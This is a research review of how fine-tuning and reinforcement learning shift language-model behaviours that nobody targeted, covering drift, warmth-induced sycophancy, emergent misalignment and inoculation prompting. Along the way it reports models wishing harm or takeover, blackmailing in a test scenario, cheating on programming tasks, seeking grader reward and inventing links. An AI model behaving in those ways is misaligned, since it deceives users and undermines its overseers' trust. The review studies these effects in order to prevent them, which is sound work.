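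Zhong did 30 runs with each version of the question. Every run started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, yet all 60 resulting models were at least somewhat different. Some claimed to have human-like feelings, one became a Party loyalist, and another wrote hyphenated word salad. The original model had always identified itself as Qwen3.5, but trained versions gave identities ranging from Llama-3 to the Guardian Angel of China. Many also claimed to be conscious, though Zhong found that a lot of them would say yes to any question.

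GRPO can turn a trivial difference in ratings into a strong training signal. Suppose the model rates 15 of its 16 answers to a prompt 9 and the other one 8. With the usual scaling by the standard deviation, the answer rated 8 gets an advantage of −3.9, the same as it would get if the model had rated it 0. Because the model being trained also gives the ratings, an accidental change in how it rates answers affects every later reward.

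RLVR lacks that feedback loop, because a program that checks mathematics doesn't change as the model does. The seed therefore probably matters less in ordinary training than in Zhong's experiment, which Zhong calls "mostly a toy project". Still, the experiment shows that models trained from the same starting weights on the same data can behave differently when the reward doesn't determine that behaviour.

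Repeated SFT runs imitate the same examples. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos repeated one SFT run on Greek examples with three different seeds, average accuracy varied by 7.7 points, but the typical chain of thought was entirely in Greek every time.

### How drift fits with sparse token shifts

These cases seem to conflict with *Sparse but Critical*, in which RLVR barely changed the predictions at more than 83% of positions. The studies differ in how new the tasks were, how long training lasted and what the researchers measured.

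Novelty may explain part of the difference, but the models' starting accuracy doesn't show it. Before training, the Qwen2.5-32B model in *Sparse but Critical* solved 8.2% of its competition problems, and Llama's first or last answer was right on about 8% of GSM8K questions. The larger model may still have been far better at writing mathematical solutions. To compare novelty properly, researchers would need to sample many attempts at each problem from each base model and count how often they give a complete, correct solution.

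Longer training gives drift more time to build up. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps of 512 responses each, or about 5.3 million responses. It had a small KL penalty, but the team replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty didn't keep the model close to its starting point. If the legibility gaps in Llama and Gemma are real, though, some kinds of drift don't require long training, because those runs went through the training data at most twice.

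How drift is measured may matter most. In a position-by-position comparison, once the RL model's text has switched from Chinese to English, the base model will usually predict English too, so only the switch itself needs to register as a shift. On Chinese prompts, QwQ-32B-Preview switched language about once every 217 tokens, or at 0.5% of positions. Even if RLVR had caused every switch, more than 99% of positions could look unchanged, even though the model mixes languages in 77% of its answers.

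The same applies to odd vocabulary. After a trained model has written "the cost of the dog" instead of "the cost of the grooming", the original model is also more likely to keep writing "the dog". The comparison would therefore record only one or two shifted tokens, even though a reader could lose track of the whole calculation.

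## Which behaviours change although no one targeted them?

Training that targets only a model's style, or one narrow skill, can also change its conduct, such as how often it guesses or agrees with a false belief. SFT has caused some of the clearest side effects. In a direct comparison, RLVR on mathematics and code caused much smaller ones. But reinforcement learning that rewards conduct can have wide effects. When OpenAI rewarded good behaviour in conversations about health, the model also cheated less at programming.

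### Short answers and open questions

*Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (Han, 2026) used supervised fine-tuning to make Qwen3.8-27B write shorter and plainer Korean. Before training, the model's median answer was at least 1,329 characters, and 97% of its answers contained bullet points. After training on 519 rewritten answers, the median was 152 characters, and fewer than 1% of answers contained bullet points.

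Han then gave the model 8,139 ambiguous questions from KoBBQ, a Korean test of social bias. Each question comes with a description that doesn't contain enough information to answer it, so the correct choice is "unknown". The original model picked one of the other options 18.6% of the time.

Han trained the model on four kinds of answer, with three runs each, to separate the effect of style from the effect of fine-tuning in general. The table shows how much each run changed the share of ambiguous questions that the model answered.

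| Training answers | Change in each run (percentage points) | Average change | Median length of the trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answers | −1.39, −1.60, −1.60 | −1.53 | 1,294 characters |
| Full answers, cut short | −0.58, −0.01, −0.87 | −0.49 | 1,306 characters |
| Rewritten in the short style | +1.34, +0.46, +0.65 | +0.82 | 115 characters |
| Short, with hedges kept | −0.64, +1.71, −2.52 | −0.48 | 195 characters |

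Training on the rewritten answers made the model guess more often in all three runs, while training on the full answers made it guess less often. The gap between their averages is 2.3 points (confidence interval 1.2 to 3.6). But in two of the three runs on rewritten answers, the increase over the original model was small enough to be chance. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the form of the training answers affects how often a model guesses than that a short style makes models guess more. The effect is also small. In a single test, storing one model's weights in a coarser number format raised the answer rate by 3.1 points without any further training.

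The drop after training on full answers is surprising because a copy of the same model wrote them. Han filtered these answers, for example to remove any with foreign text, so they weren't a random sample of the model's usual output. Even so, training a model on text close to its own writing changed an untargeted behaviour more than the new style did.

Training on full answers cut to the length of the rewritten ones didn't teach the model to be brief. A likely reason is that a cut answer begins as the model would have begun anyway, so the model can learn to stop early only from the token that ends the answer. More than half of the answers in the top two rows reached the 700-token limit, which could hide a modest difference in length, but the model clearly didn't learn to write answers of about 150 characters.

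The cuts also reduced the share of training answers with hedges from 51.5% to 23.5%, and the share with clarifying questions from 33.7% to 8.7%. Han built the fourth set to separate the effect of brevity from that of hedging, but the results of its three runs varied too widely to do so. Han therefore declines to name a single cause.

After style training, the model gave more stereotyped answers to ambiguous questions because it answered them more often. When it did answer, it chose the stereotyped option about 86% of the time, both before and after training. Han warns that this steady rate doesn't show that the model's underlying preferences stayed the same, because it answered a partly different set of questions after training.

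Style training had a much larger effect on investment advice. Korean industry rules require warnings, such as that customers may lose their money. The original model gave 27.6% of the required warnings, and the style-trained model gave 6.1%. When Han told both models how long their answers should be, the gap shrank to 3 to 5 percentage points at 400 and 800 characters, and there was no clear gap at 100 or 200. Shorter answers alone are therefore enough to produce most of the loss. These results are less secure than those on KoBBQ, because Han's records can't confirm which model wrote which answers.

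In a later stage of the same project, the reverse happened, and training aimed at conduct changed the model's wording. Han used DPO to make the style-trained model abstain more on questions about social groups. Chinese characters in its Korean answers to unrelated prompts then rose from 5 to 31 per 10,000.

### Warmth and wrong answers

Han's style training removed content as well as changing its form. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tried to change only tone. They had chatbot replies from real conversations with people rewritten to sound warmer with the same content, then used SFT to train five models, ranging from Llama-8b to GPT-4o, on the results. The training set contained 1,617 conversations, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them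 less reliable* (2025).

All five models became less accurate. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points, which corresponds to multiplying the odds of a wrong answer by about 1.5. (The abstract's figure of 10 to 30 points is higher than this average.)

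The gap between warm and original models grew to 11 points when users also stated a false belief and to 11.9 when they said they were sad, but it narrowed to 5.2 when they expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it.

Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. The warm models wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only to 7.0 points. Their scores on knowledge and mathematics benchmarks barely changed, except for one model's score on a general knowledge test, and they refused harmful requests about as often as before. The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, so fine-tuning on these conversations doesn't by itself make models less accurate.

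The rewriting may have softened some corrections in the warmer replies. If so, SFT taught the models directly to soften corrections, and the loss of accuracy was less of a side effect. But Ibrahim and colleagues also asked two of the original models to be warm, without any training. Errors rose then too, though the increase was smaller and less consistent, so at least part of the link between warmth and error was already in the models. The researchers suggest that the link comes from human writing, in which people who want to seem warm often avoid contradicting others.

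### Side effects of learning mathematics and code

In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) directly compared the side effects of SFT and RLVR. They trained four chat models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems or write programs. They then tested 15 aspects of behaviour that this training didn't target, such as refusing harmful requests, agreeing with users and accepting shutdown.

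Across 60 combinations of model and test, scores moved up or down by an average of 4.96 percentage points after SFT and 1.53 after RLVR. Elcock and colleagues treated a change of less than 5 points as negligible. By that standard, SFT clearly changed 18 scores and left 32 effectively unchanged, while RLVR clearly changed 3 and left 47 effectively unchanged. The remaining 10 scores for each method were too uncertain to classify.

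RLVR changed three behaviours, all in the largest model. That model became harder to trick into harmful answers and less likely to endorse stereotypes, but more likely to invent facts about things that don't exist.

The averages may understate how much the models' behaviour changed. Each of the 60 results combines a model trained on mathematics with one trained on code, so a rise in one and a fall in the other would cancel out. The finer measures that make up the scores changed by an average of 8.76 points after SFT.

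Elcock and colleagues used a KL penalty with RLVR, which could explain some of RLVR's advantage. When they added a KL penalty to SFT for two of the models, the average change fell from 4.68 points to 2.29 at the strongest setting. The penalty reduced improvements as well as harms. It probably isn't the whole explanation, because Shenfeld and colleagues' models forgot less under reinforcement learning than under SFT, even without a KL penalty.

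These results don't show that reinforcement learning could make a model warmer or briefer without the side effects that Han and Ibrahim and colleagues found. A program that checks mathematics doesn't reward warmth. Reinforcement learning with a reward model that favours warmth might cause the same errors, but none of these studies trained for the same style by both methods.

The 15 tests could also miss other kinds of change. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that capability-focused reinforcement learning made an OpenAI model more likely to act on its beliefs about what a grader rewards.

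### What general preferences change

Preference training is more likely to reward general habits of behaviour than training with a mathematics checker. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset. They ran SFT on the preferred responses, then either PPO or DPO, and tested the models at each stage. The table compares the finished models with the originals.

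| Behaviour | What the test measured | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Machine ethics | Failing to recognise that an immoral action is wrong | 31% fewer failures |
| Toxicity | The most toxic of five continuations of a prompt | No clear change |
| Stereotypes | Agreeing with a biased statement | 150% more agreement |
| Truthfulness | Picking the true answer from several options | 25% lower accuracy |
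| Privacy | Revealing details the user had asked it to protect | 12% more leaks |

These are relative changes. On the ethics test, for example, the failure rate fell from 56.8% to 38.3% with PPO and to 40.3% with DPO. SFT caused most of the change in stereotypes and truthfulness, as it did for safety behaviour in Gemini. The rise in privacy leaks came mainly from PPO and DPO.

The gain in ethics may be smaller than it looks. Every action in that test was immoral, and the models had to say whether it was against human morality, so a model that always said yes would have scored perfectly. The same model would have had the worst possible score on stereotypes, where models had to say whether they agreed with a biased statement. A general tendency to say yes could explain both results. Li and colleagues suggest that the dataset made the models more inclined to agree with users, and they explain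 the privacy leaks in a similar way. Including harmless actions in the ethics test would show how much of the improvement was real.

SFT and preference training had opposite effects on toxicity. About 5.7% of the preferred responses were highly toxic, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones. SFT on the preferred responses made the models slightly more toxic. PPO and DPO, which respond to the difference between the two sets, then made them less toxic, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

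### When conduct spreads between domains

The best-known unplanned change is emergent misalignment, in which narrow training causes harmful behaviour well beyond the training task. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to write insecure code in answer to simple programming requests. The models' answers then included wishes to harm people or take over the world in conversations that had nothing to do with code.

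Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) report a similar effect at OpenAI in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*. After they fine-tuned a model to give inaccurate or unsafe answers about health, its scores also fell on tests unrelated to health. They fell by 0.36 on a general test of misalignment and by 0.46 on a set of questions about alignment, on a scale from 0 to 1.

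The same team asked whether good conduct could spread in the same way. They wrote realistic conversations to test 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about risk, in 12 domains such as health, law and engineering. They trained one model on a mix of 95% ordinary reinforcement learning data and 5% these conversations. The baseline started from the same point and used the same amount of computing, but trained only on the ordinary data.

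The model with the added conversations beat the baseline on 44 of the 53 independent evaluations, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. The improvement was statistically significant on 30, and the model did significantly worse on 3. On the 16 evaluations that used data from real users, it did better on 14, but the average gain was only 3.6 points.

Jagadeesh and colleagues ran three further experiments to find out where the gains came from:

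- With conversations about health only, the model did better on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. Its score for avoiding cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40.
- With all health and science conversations removed, the model still improved on evaluations about health.
- With the original conversations but a reward for general helpfulness, the model didn't improve significantly on any of 10 representative evaluations. Rewarding the beneficial traits had improved 7 of them.

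The last experiment is good evidence that the reward, rather than exposure to the conversations, caused the improvement. The error bars cover variation between test questions but not between training runs, so one lucky run could have inflated any single comparison. Luck is less likely to explain why all three models rewarded for beneficial traits improved while the one rewarded for helpfulness did not.

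These gains are less clearly untargeted, because a model that has learned to be truthful about medicine should also do better on tests of deception. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that training and evaluations may share such features. Refusals are a better example of an unplanned change. They rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chat. But refusals don't account for most of the gains, since the model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the team counted only prompts that neither model refused.

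The trained model was also harder to push into bad behaviour. A prompt asking for poor medical guidance lowered its average score by 0.12, compared with 0.25 for the baseline, while a prompt asking for careful guidance helped both models about equally. The trained model also resisted fine-tuning on bad medical advice better than a model without reinforcement learning. That last comparison can't show whether rewarding good traits made the difference, because any long run of reinforcement learning might have had the same effect.

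### One character or shared circuitry?

One explanation for these patterns is that training a model to show one trait selects a character that has other traits too. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model learns to imitate many characters, or personas, in pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, each training example is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is.

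Suppose a model plays a competent assistant with 99% probability and a saboteur with 1%. When a user asks for ordinary code, the assistant makes it insecure 1% of the time, and the saboteur does so 50% of the time. Each insecure training example therefore multiplies the odds of the saboteur by 50, and after two examples the saboteur's probability is 96%. If the saboteur talks about harming people in 10% of its replies and the assistant never does, such talk becomes almost a hundred times as common, although no training example contained any.

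This account also explains why a remedy called inoculation prompting works. When researchers train a model on the same insecure code but change the prompts so that the user asks for it, the model doesn't become broadly misaligned. In the example, both characters would comply with such a request, so the code would no longer be evidence for the saboteur. Marks and colleagues also describe a less sinister case, in which a model trained to use archaic names for birds also says the United States has 38 states, as a nineteenth-century writer might.

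Another explanation is that training strengthens separate behaviours that happen to share parts of the network. Ren and Sutherland's formula describes this kind of side effect. Elcock and colleagues suggest that early SFT updates may similarly disturb many behaviours at once, before later updates become more specific to the task. In some of their models, sycophancy got worse early in training and then partly recovered, even as the network's internal activations kept moving away from those of the original model.

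The two accounts are compatible, since many behaviours can share a network's representation of a character. But they predict different changes in untargeted behaviours. If training selects a persona, behaviours that people associate with the same kind of character should change together, and the context of the training examples should matter. If behaviours only share circuitry, the changes need not form a coherent personality, and they could differ between models that store the same skills differently.

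Experiments on networks' internals support the persona account of emergent misalignment. Marks and colleagues cite work on GPT-4o that found an internal feature active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening or weakening this feature made misaligned behaviour more or less common. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* reports that the vectors researchers use to track traits can also control them. Marks and colleagues caution that features carried over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than those a model learns later, which would bias this kind of research towards their view.

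A single persona explains other results less well. After SFT on mathematics or code, the scores Elcock and colleagues measured rose about as often as they fell, in no pattern that suggested an obvious persona. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared many OpenAI models and found that scores on different alignment evaluations were only weakly correlated, at 0.107 on average. One common factor explained only 28% of the variation, though this is more than chance would produce. Han's runs on short, hedged answers also fit the persona account poorly, because the same training answers made the model guess more in one run and less in two others. A change of persona also doesn't readily explain why training on social bias put Chinese characters into Korean answers, or why a model can acquire a love of owls from sequences of numbers.

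The persona account can also fit many results after the fact. Li and colleagues' models became better at condemning immoral acts but worse on stereotypes, which is odd for a simply good or bad character but natural for one eager to please. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models agreed with more false beliefs but refused harmful requests as often as before, so explaining their behaviour would require a different character, perhaps one that is kind and dislikes confrontation. To test the account properly, researchers would have to specify the character before measuring the side effects. The circuitry account has the same weakness unless researchers measure in advance which behaviours share weights.

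A persona's preferences can affect text that the persona isn't writing. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which the user promised an enjoyable task if a coin came up heads and a harmful one if it came up tails. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many versions of this test, its base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability. Later training had therefore changed next-token probabilities in the user's part of the conversation, although developers train the model to write the Assistant's part.

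## How can developers predict and control which features move?

Developers can forecast some side effects by checking, before training, whether the reward or the preference data favours or penalises a habit. Once they know which habit to expect, they can often suppress it by changing the reward or the training answers. But these methods tend to change neighbouring features too, and they help much less with habits that nobody has thought to look for. Developers therefore also need a test to distinguish real side effects from noise.

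### What a sound test needs

For this test, researchers save checkpoints before and after each stage of training and give them all the same prompts. The prompts should be unlike the training task, so a model trained on mathematics should get requests for letters, recipes and advice. Researchers then measure how often each feature appears and how probable its tokens are in fixed contexts.

Any long training run may change a model somewhat, whatever it rewards. A control run helps separate this change from the effect of the reward. It starts from the same checkpoint and uses the same prompts and amount of compute, but its reward is unrelated to the feature. The reward's side effect on the feature is the change in the real run minus the change in the control run.

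Rare features need a lot of responses. Suppose a phrase rises from 2% of responses to 3%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise with a two-sided 5% test, researchers need this many responses from each checkpoint:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.97) / 0.01² ≈ 3,800

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance test and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Detecting a rise from 20% to 30% would take only about 290.

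The formula assumes that responses are independent, but responses to paraphrases of the same question aren't. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) wrote six paraphrases of most questions and used the question, not the paraphrase, as the unit of analysis. If the answers to six paraphrases have a correlation of 0.4, the number of responses needed triples (1 + 5 × 0.4 = 3) to about 11,500.

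Developers can't tell from more responses whether a second training run would have had the same effect. Suppose a phrase's frequency varies between random seeds with a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points. The difference between one real run and one control run then has a standard deviation of about 1 point, as large as the rise in the example. With five runs of each, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of 0.44 points. Reflection AI acknowledges that its confidence intervals for comparing versions of Beam leave out this variation, as most published intervals do.

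Kaplan adapted further checks from how laboratories calibrate a scale. The first compares two samples from an unchanged model, which should show no difference. Another introduces a side effect of known strength to see when the test detects it. Kaplan fine-tuned two small models on medical advice, varying the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all, with the all-correct version as the control. A report of no change also has to include how large a change the test could have missed. For example, if a phrase never appears in 1,000 responses, its true rate could still be as high as 0.3%.

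By default, Qwen3.5-9B reasons before it answers, and in that setting its answers were indistinguishable from the control's even when three-quarters of its training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its behaviour got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. Most tests would have missed this change because it did not show in the default setting.

### Training one trait and measuring eleven

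A single overall score can also hide a side effect. In a preliminary run, Kaplan found clear shifts in two kinds of behaviour, although the average over seven kinds didn't move. *Side Effects of Character Training* (2026) scores many traits separately. Researchers gave moral dilemmas to 11 versions of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, each trained by DPO and then SFT to show one trait, such as humour, sarcasm or goodness. Models judged which of two answers better fitted a written description of each trait. The results form an 11-by-11 matrix. The diagonal shows whether the training worked, and the other 110 cells show its side effects.

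The scores use an Elo scale, like chess ratings, with the original model at zero. Training raised the intended trait by 156 points on average, with gains ranging from 15 for goodness to 241 for sycophancy. But the model trained to be sarcastic also gained 140 points on misalignment, more than the model trained to be misaligned (115). Goodness fell after training on each of the other ten traits, including "loving". The researchers think this happened because the original model had already learned to be helpful and harmless, so almost any further training moved it away from that.

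The researchers also put the trait descriptions in the original model's prompt instead of training on them. A prompt asking for sarcasm didn't make the model seem misaligned. The mathematical trait rose by 223 points with training but fell by 26 with a prompt. Developers therefore can't rely on a prompt to predict what training will do.

The link between sarcasm and misalignment needs confirming. The researchers trained only one model per trait, so a single unusual training run could explain a surprising result. A sarcastic reply to a moral dilemma may also sound callous without reflecting a wider change in the model. In addition, the misaligned model was one of the judges, and the researchers acknowledge that it may judge badly.

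### Forecasting a habit before training

Reflection AI's forecasts for Beam used a few dozen groups of scored responses, which are enough to forecast a common habit but not a rare one. If a habit appears in six responses across 36 groups of eight, its estimated rate is about 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.8% to 4.5%. The estimate of how much the reward favours the habit would also depend on just those six responses.

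A checkpoint's score before reinforcement learning can also be a misleading guide to how fast it will improve. When the company rewrote the reasoning in its SFT conversations to be shorter and less formulaic, the quality of the model's answers didn't change, but the model trained on the rewritten conversations improved much faster under the same reinforcement learning recipe.

With SFT or DPO, the side effects come from a fixed dataset, but they are hard to spot by reading it. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, asked machine learning researchers to predict which behaviour a dataset would induce. The researchers were right in 63% of trials, where guessing would give 50%, while a frontier language model was right in 86%. Many of the datasets came from an automated search for side effects that readers wouldn't expect, so people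 would probably do better on ordinary data.

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) automate part of the work of reading preference data. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations into many features, each ideally corresponding to one concept. They run it on the preferred and rejected responses, group features that tend to occur together, and compare how active each group is in the two sets of responses. A language model then describes each group in words. A person can browse the groups, read examples and decide which concepts the model should not learn.

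The researchers tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, using Dolci, the public data behind Olmo 3. They used the differences they had found in the preference data to predict how the model's responses would change after DPO. The predictions explained 90% of the variation in how much each group changed, but only 58% when they were about a particular kind of prompt, such as physics questions. Many of these kinds made up only about 0.1% of the data, too little to change the model much.

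This is strong evidence that the contrast between preferred and rejected responses determines what a model learns from DPO. But the test prompts also came from Dolci, so the 90% figure doesn't measure how well the method predicts behaviour on prompts very different from the training data.

The audit found that some preference pairs rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, and the model did become easier to trick into harmful answers after DPO. Other pairs rewarded flattering replies to speculative physics, or links in answers on sensitive topics. The links in the model's own answers were almost always invented.

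### Changing what the reward pays for

Reflection AI used filters and changes to the reward to suppress Beam's unwanted formatting habits, which included template-heavy answers and needless Markdown.

After training on some tasks that required it to ask a simulated user for missing information, Beam also began asking unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations. The team added two automatic graders to the reward for helpfulness. One penalised unnecessary content, such as follow-up questions, and the other penalised answers that held something back, such as by asking for clarification instead of answering. The size of each penalty depended on how often the grader's flags matched human labels. These penalties reduced the unnecessary questions. The team also penalised length because its reward model favoured long answers.

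Such penalties need regular revision. Reflection AI collected new human ratings every two weeks and found that raters cared most about completeness when judging early, weak checkpoints, but put more weight on focus as the model improved. A fixed length penalty could therefore be too harsh early in training and too weak later.

Bhalla and colleagues describe a general version of this method, reward shaping. If s measures how strongly a response shows an unwanted concept, training uses the reward

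r′ = r − λs

where λ sets the strength of the correction. At the optimum under a KL penalty, a correction that exactly matches the accidental reward cancels its effect. But the match has to be close when β is small. Take the earlier example in which 40% of answers use lists and a reward model adds 0.2 for a list. At β = 0.05, a correction of 0.2 keeps lists at 40%. A correction of 0.15 would let them rise to 64%, and one of 0.25 would push them down to 20%.

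A second difficulty is that s may measure more than the developer intends. Bhalla and colleagues tried to stop DPO from increasing the use of bold type, em dashes, emoji, horizontal rules and tables, targeting one at a time. Reward shaping and token filtering, which leaves tokens showing a concept out of training, worked best. They brought formatting back towards its level after SFT with little loss of accuracy on general benchmarks. But targeting one kind of formatting usually reduced the others too. Measures based on the sparse autoencoder were more specific but removed less of the formatting overall.

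Larger corrections can also reduce accuracy. When the researchers used reward shaping to make the model more playful, playfulness rose steadily with λ while benchmark scores fell roughly in proportion. Narrow habits were harder to control. Of four behaviours tied to particular prompts, including flattery about physics, only inventing links decreased by a statistically reliable amount.

### Why deleting examples often fails

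Deleting the SFT examples that show a trait often doesn't remove the trait. Google DeepMind investigated why in the June 2026 post on Gemini's three odd traits. To measure negative emotion, researchers repeatedly told the model that it was wrong and rated the emotion in its replies. To measure date confusion, they asked it to summarise documents from 2026 and counted how often its replies expressed doubt about the date. The third trait was blackmailing someone in a contrived scenario.

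In the main experiment, the researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash's base model on answers to 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data, varying the source of the answers. Date confusion and blackmail persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, but not when the answers came from Olmo's original data or from the models Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. The table shows how these results bear on seven explanations the researchers had proposed.

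| Why a trait might survive filtering | Evidence from date confusion and blackmail |
|---|---|
| Mild examples slip past the filter, and the model generalises from them | Still possible |
| The trait passes through unrelated text by subliminal learning | Less likely, as teacher and student had different initial weights |
| The model learns that it is Gemini and copies what pretraining text associates with Gemini | Less likely in its simplest form, as the three traits behaved differently |
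| The remaining answers imply an assistant that would also have the trait | Still possible |
| The prompts don't cover the situation, so the model falls back on pretraining | Unlikely, as changing only the answers removed the traits |
| The choice of prompts itself teaches the trait | Unlikely, for the same reason |
| Pretraining fixed the trait permanently | Unlikely, for the same reason |

The evidence against subliminal learning is only partial, because Tang and colleagues later found that traits sometimes pass between models with different initial weights. Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the prompts changed and depended little on which model had written the answers.

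The researchers then looked for the answers responsible. For 734 of the 10,000 prompts, the answer from Gemini or Olmo mentioned a date. Using Olmo's answers for these prompts and Gemini's for the rest removed the date confusion, but deleting the same prompts had almost no effect. The results were similar for blackmail, using the 540 prompts on which either model had role-played.

A likely reason is that after deletion the model still generalises from the other Gemini answers, while a replacement gives it an example of different behaviour. Replacing answers therefore works better than deleting them, at least for these two traits. But it requires a second model that lacks the trait, and the student may pick up that model's other habits.

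Filters can also miss most of the relevant data. Bhalla and colleagues deleted preference pairs containing one kind of questionable fan fiction, but DPO still tended to make the model write more of that fan fiction. They later found a much larger set of similar examples in the SFT data.

### Asking for a trait in order to lose it

Inoculation prompting changes the prompts in the training data but keeps the unwanted answers. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) rewrote the answers to grade-school mathematics questions in Spanish and in capital letters. After training on this data, GPT-4.1 also used Spanish and capitals in general conversation. They then added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and removed it for testing. This time the model almost never replied in Spanish but still often wrote in capitals. When the instruction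 was to capitalise instead, the model replied in Spanish but not in capitals.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, which reduces the pressure to change the model's general behaviour. The arithmetic of SFT supports this, because the push on the correct token's logit is 1 minus the token's probability. If the first Spanish word of an answer has a probability of 1% without the instruction and 95% with it, the instruction reduces the push from 0.99 to 0.05, a factor of about twenty. The capitals are just as surprising with the instruction as without it, so the model still learns them.

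To see this happen during training, the researchers tracked the log-probabilities of fixed responses in Qwen2.5-7B. When they inoculated Spanish, English responses in capitals soon became highly probable, while the probability of Spanish responses in ordinary letters rose but quickly levelled off.

The instruction has to describe the trait. A prompt that mentioned subtle errors in code reduced the broad misalignment caused by training on insecure code, but a very similar prompt without that detail did not. The model also has to follow the instruction. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that some prompts asking for harmful behaviour produced little of it, perhaps because the model refused. Such a prompt does little to make the harmful training answers less surprising to the model.

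Inoculation has side effects. In GPT-4.1, but not in Qwen, inoculating against Spanish also weakened the learning of capitals. The trait can also come back. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), misaligned behaviour reappeared under prompts that resembled those used in training, such as one in which the assistant was "in quarantine mode".

*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) tries to prevent this by replacing the English description with a newly coined token that users can't type. After ordinary inoculation, typing the trait's label made 12–32% of answers misaligned in the main tests. After inoculation with the new token, at most 8% were. However, OLMo lost part of the trait the researchers wanted it to learn, although Qwen and Gemini kept it.

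Tan and colleagues tested inoculation only with SFT. When Bhalla and colleagues tried it during DPO, to stop the model from becoming more compliant with harmful requests, they saw no consistent improvement. Developers also have to know about a trait before they can ask for it, so they need an audit to find it first.

### What a stronger KL penalty can protect

Unlike these methods, a KL penalty doesn't require developers to name the habit they want to prevent. It holds neutral features in place well, especially when β is large.

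The penalty, however, restrains a habit that the reward favours by accident only as much as it restrains everything else the reward favours. Suppose again that a correct answer earns 1 and a list earns an extra 0.2. Raising β from 0.5 to 1 lowers the share of answers with lists from 50% to 45%, but also the share of correct answers from 88% to 73%. For any β, the shift in log-odds is five times as large for correctness as for lists. Developers can change that ratio only by changing the reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) therefore calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge", which limits the damage from a flawed reward without fixing the reward itself.

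The penalty also does little to preserve variety. *ARMOR* (2026) points out that it doesn't directly penalise the loss of responses that the starting model wrote. Suppose 5% of a model's letters open with an unusual greeting. If the model drops that greeting and keeps the other openings in proportion, the KL divergence is ln(1/0.95), or about 0.05. At β = 0.05, this lowers the reward by about 0.003, while a correct answer adds 1.

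The standard penalty, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, covers only the training prompts, so during a run on mathematics it doesn't measure changes in how the model writes letters. Developers could add a second penalty computed on everyday prompts, but that would take more compute, and the unusual greeting could still disappear with almost no increase in the penalty.
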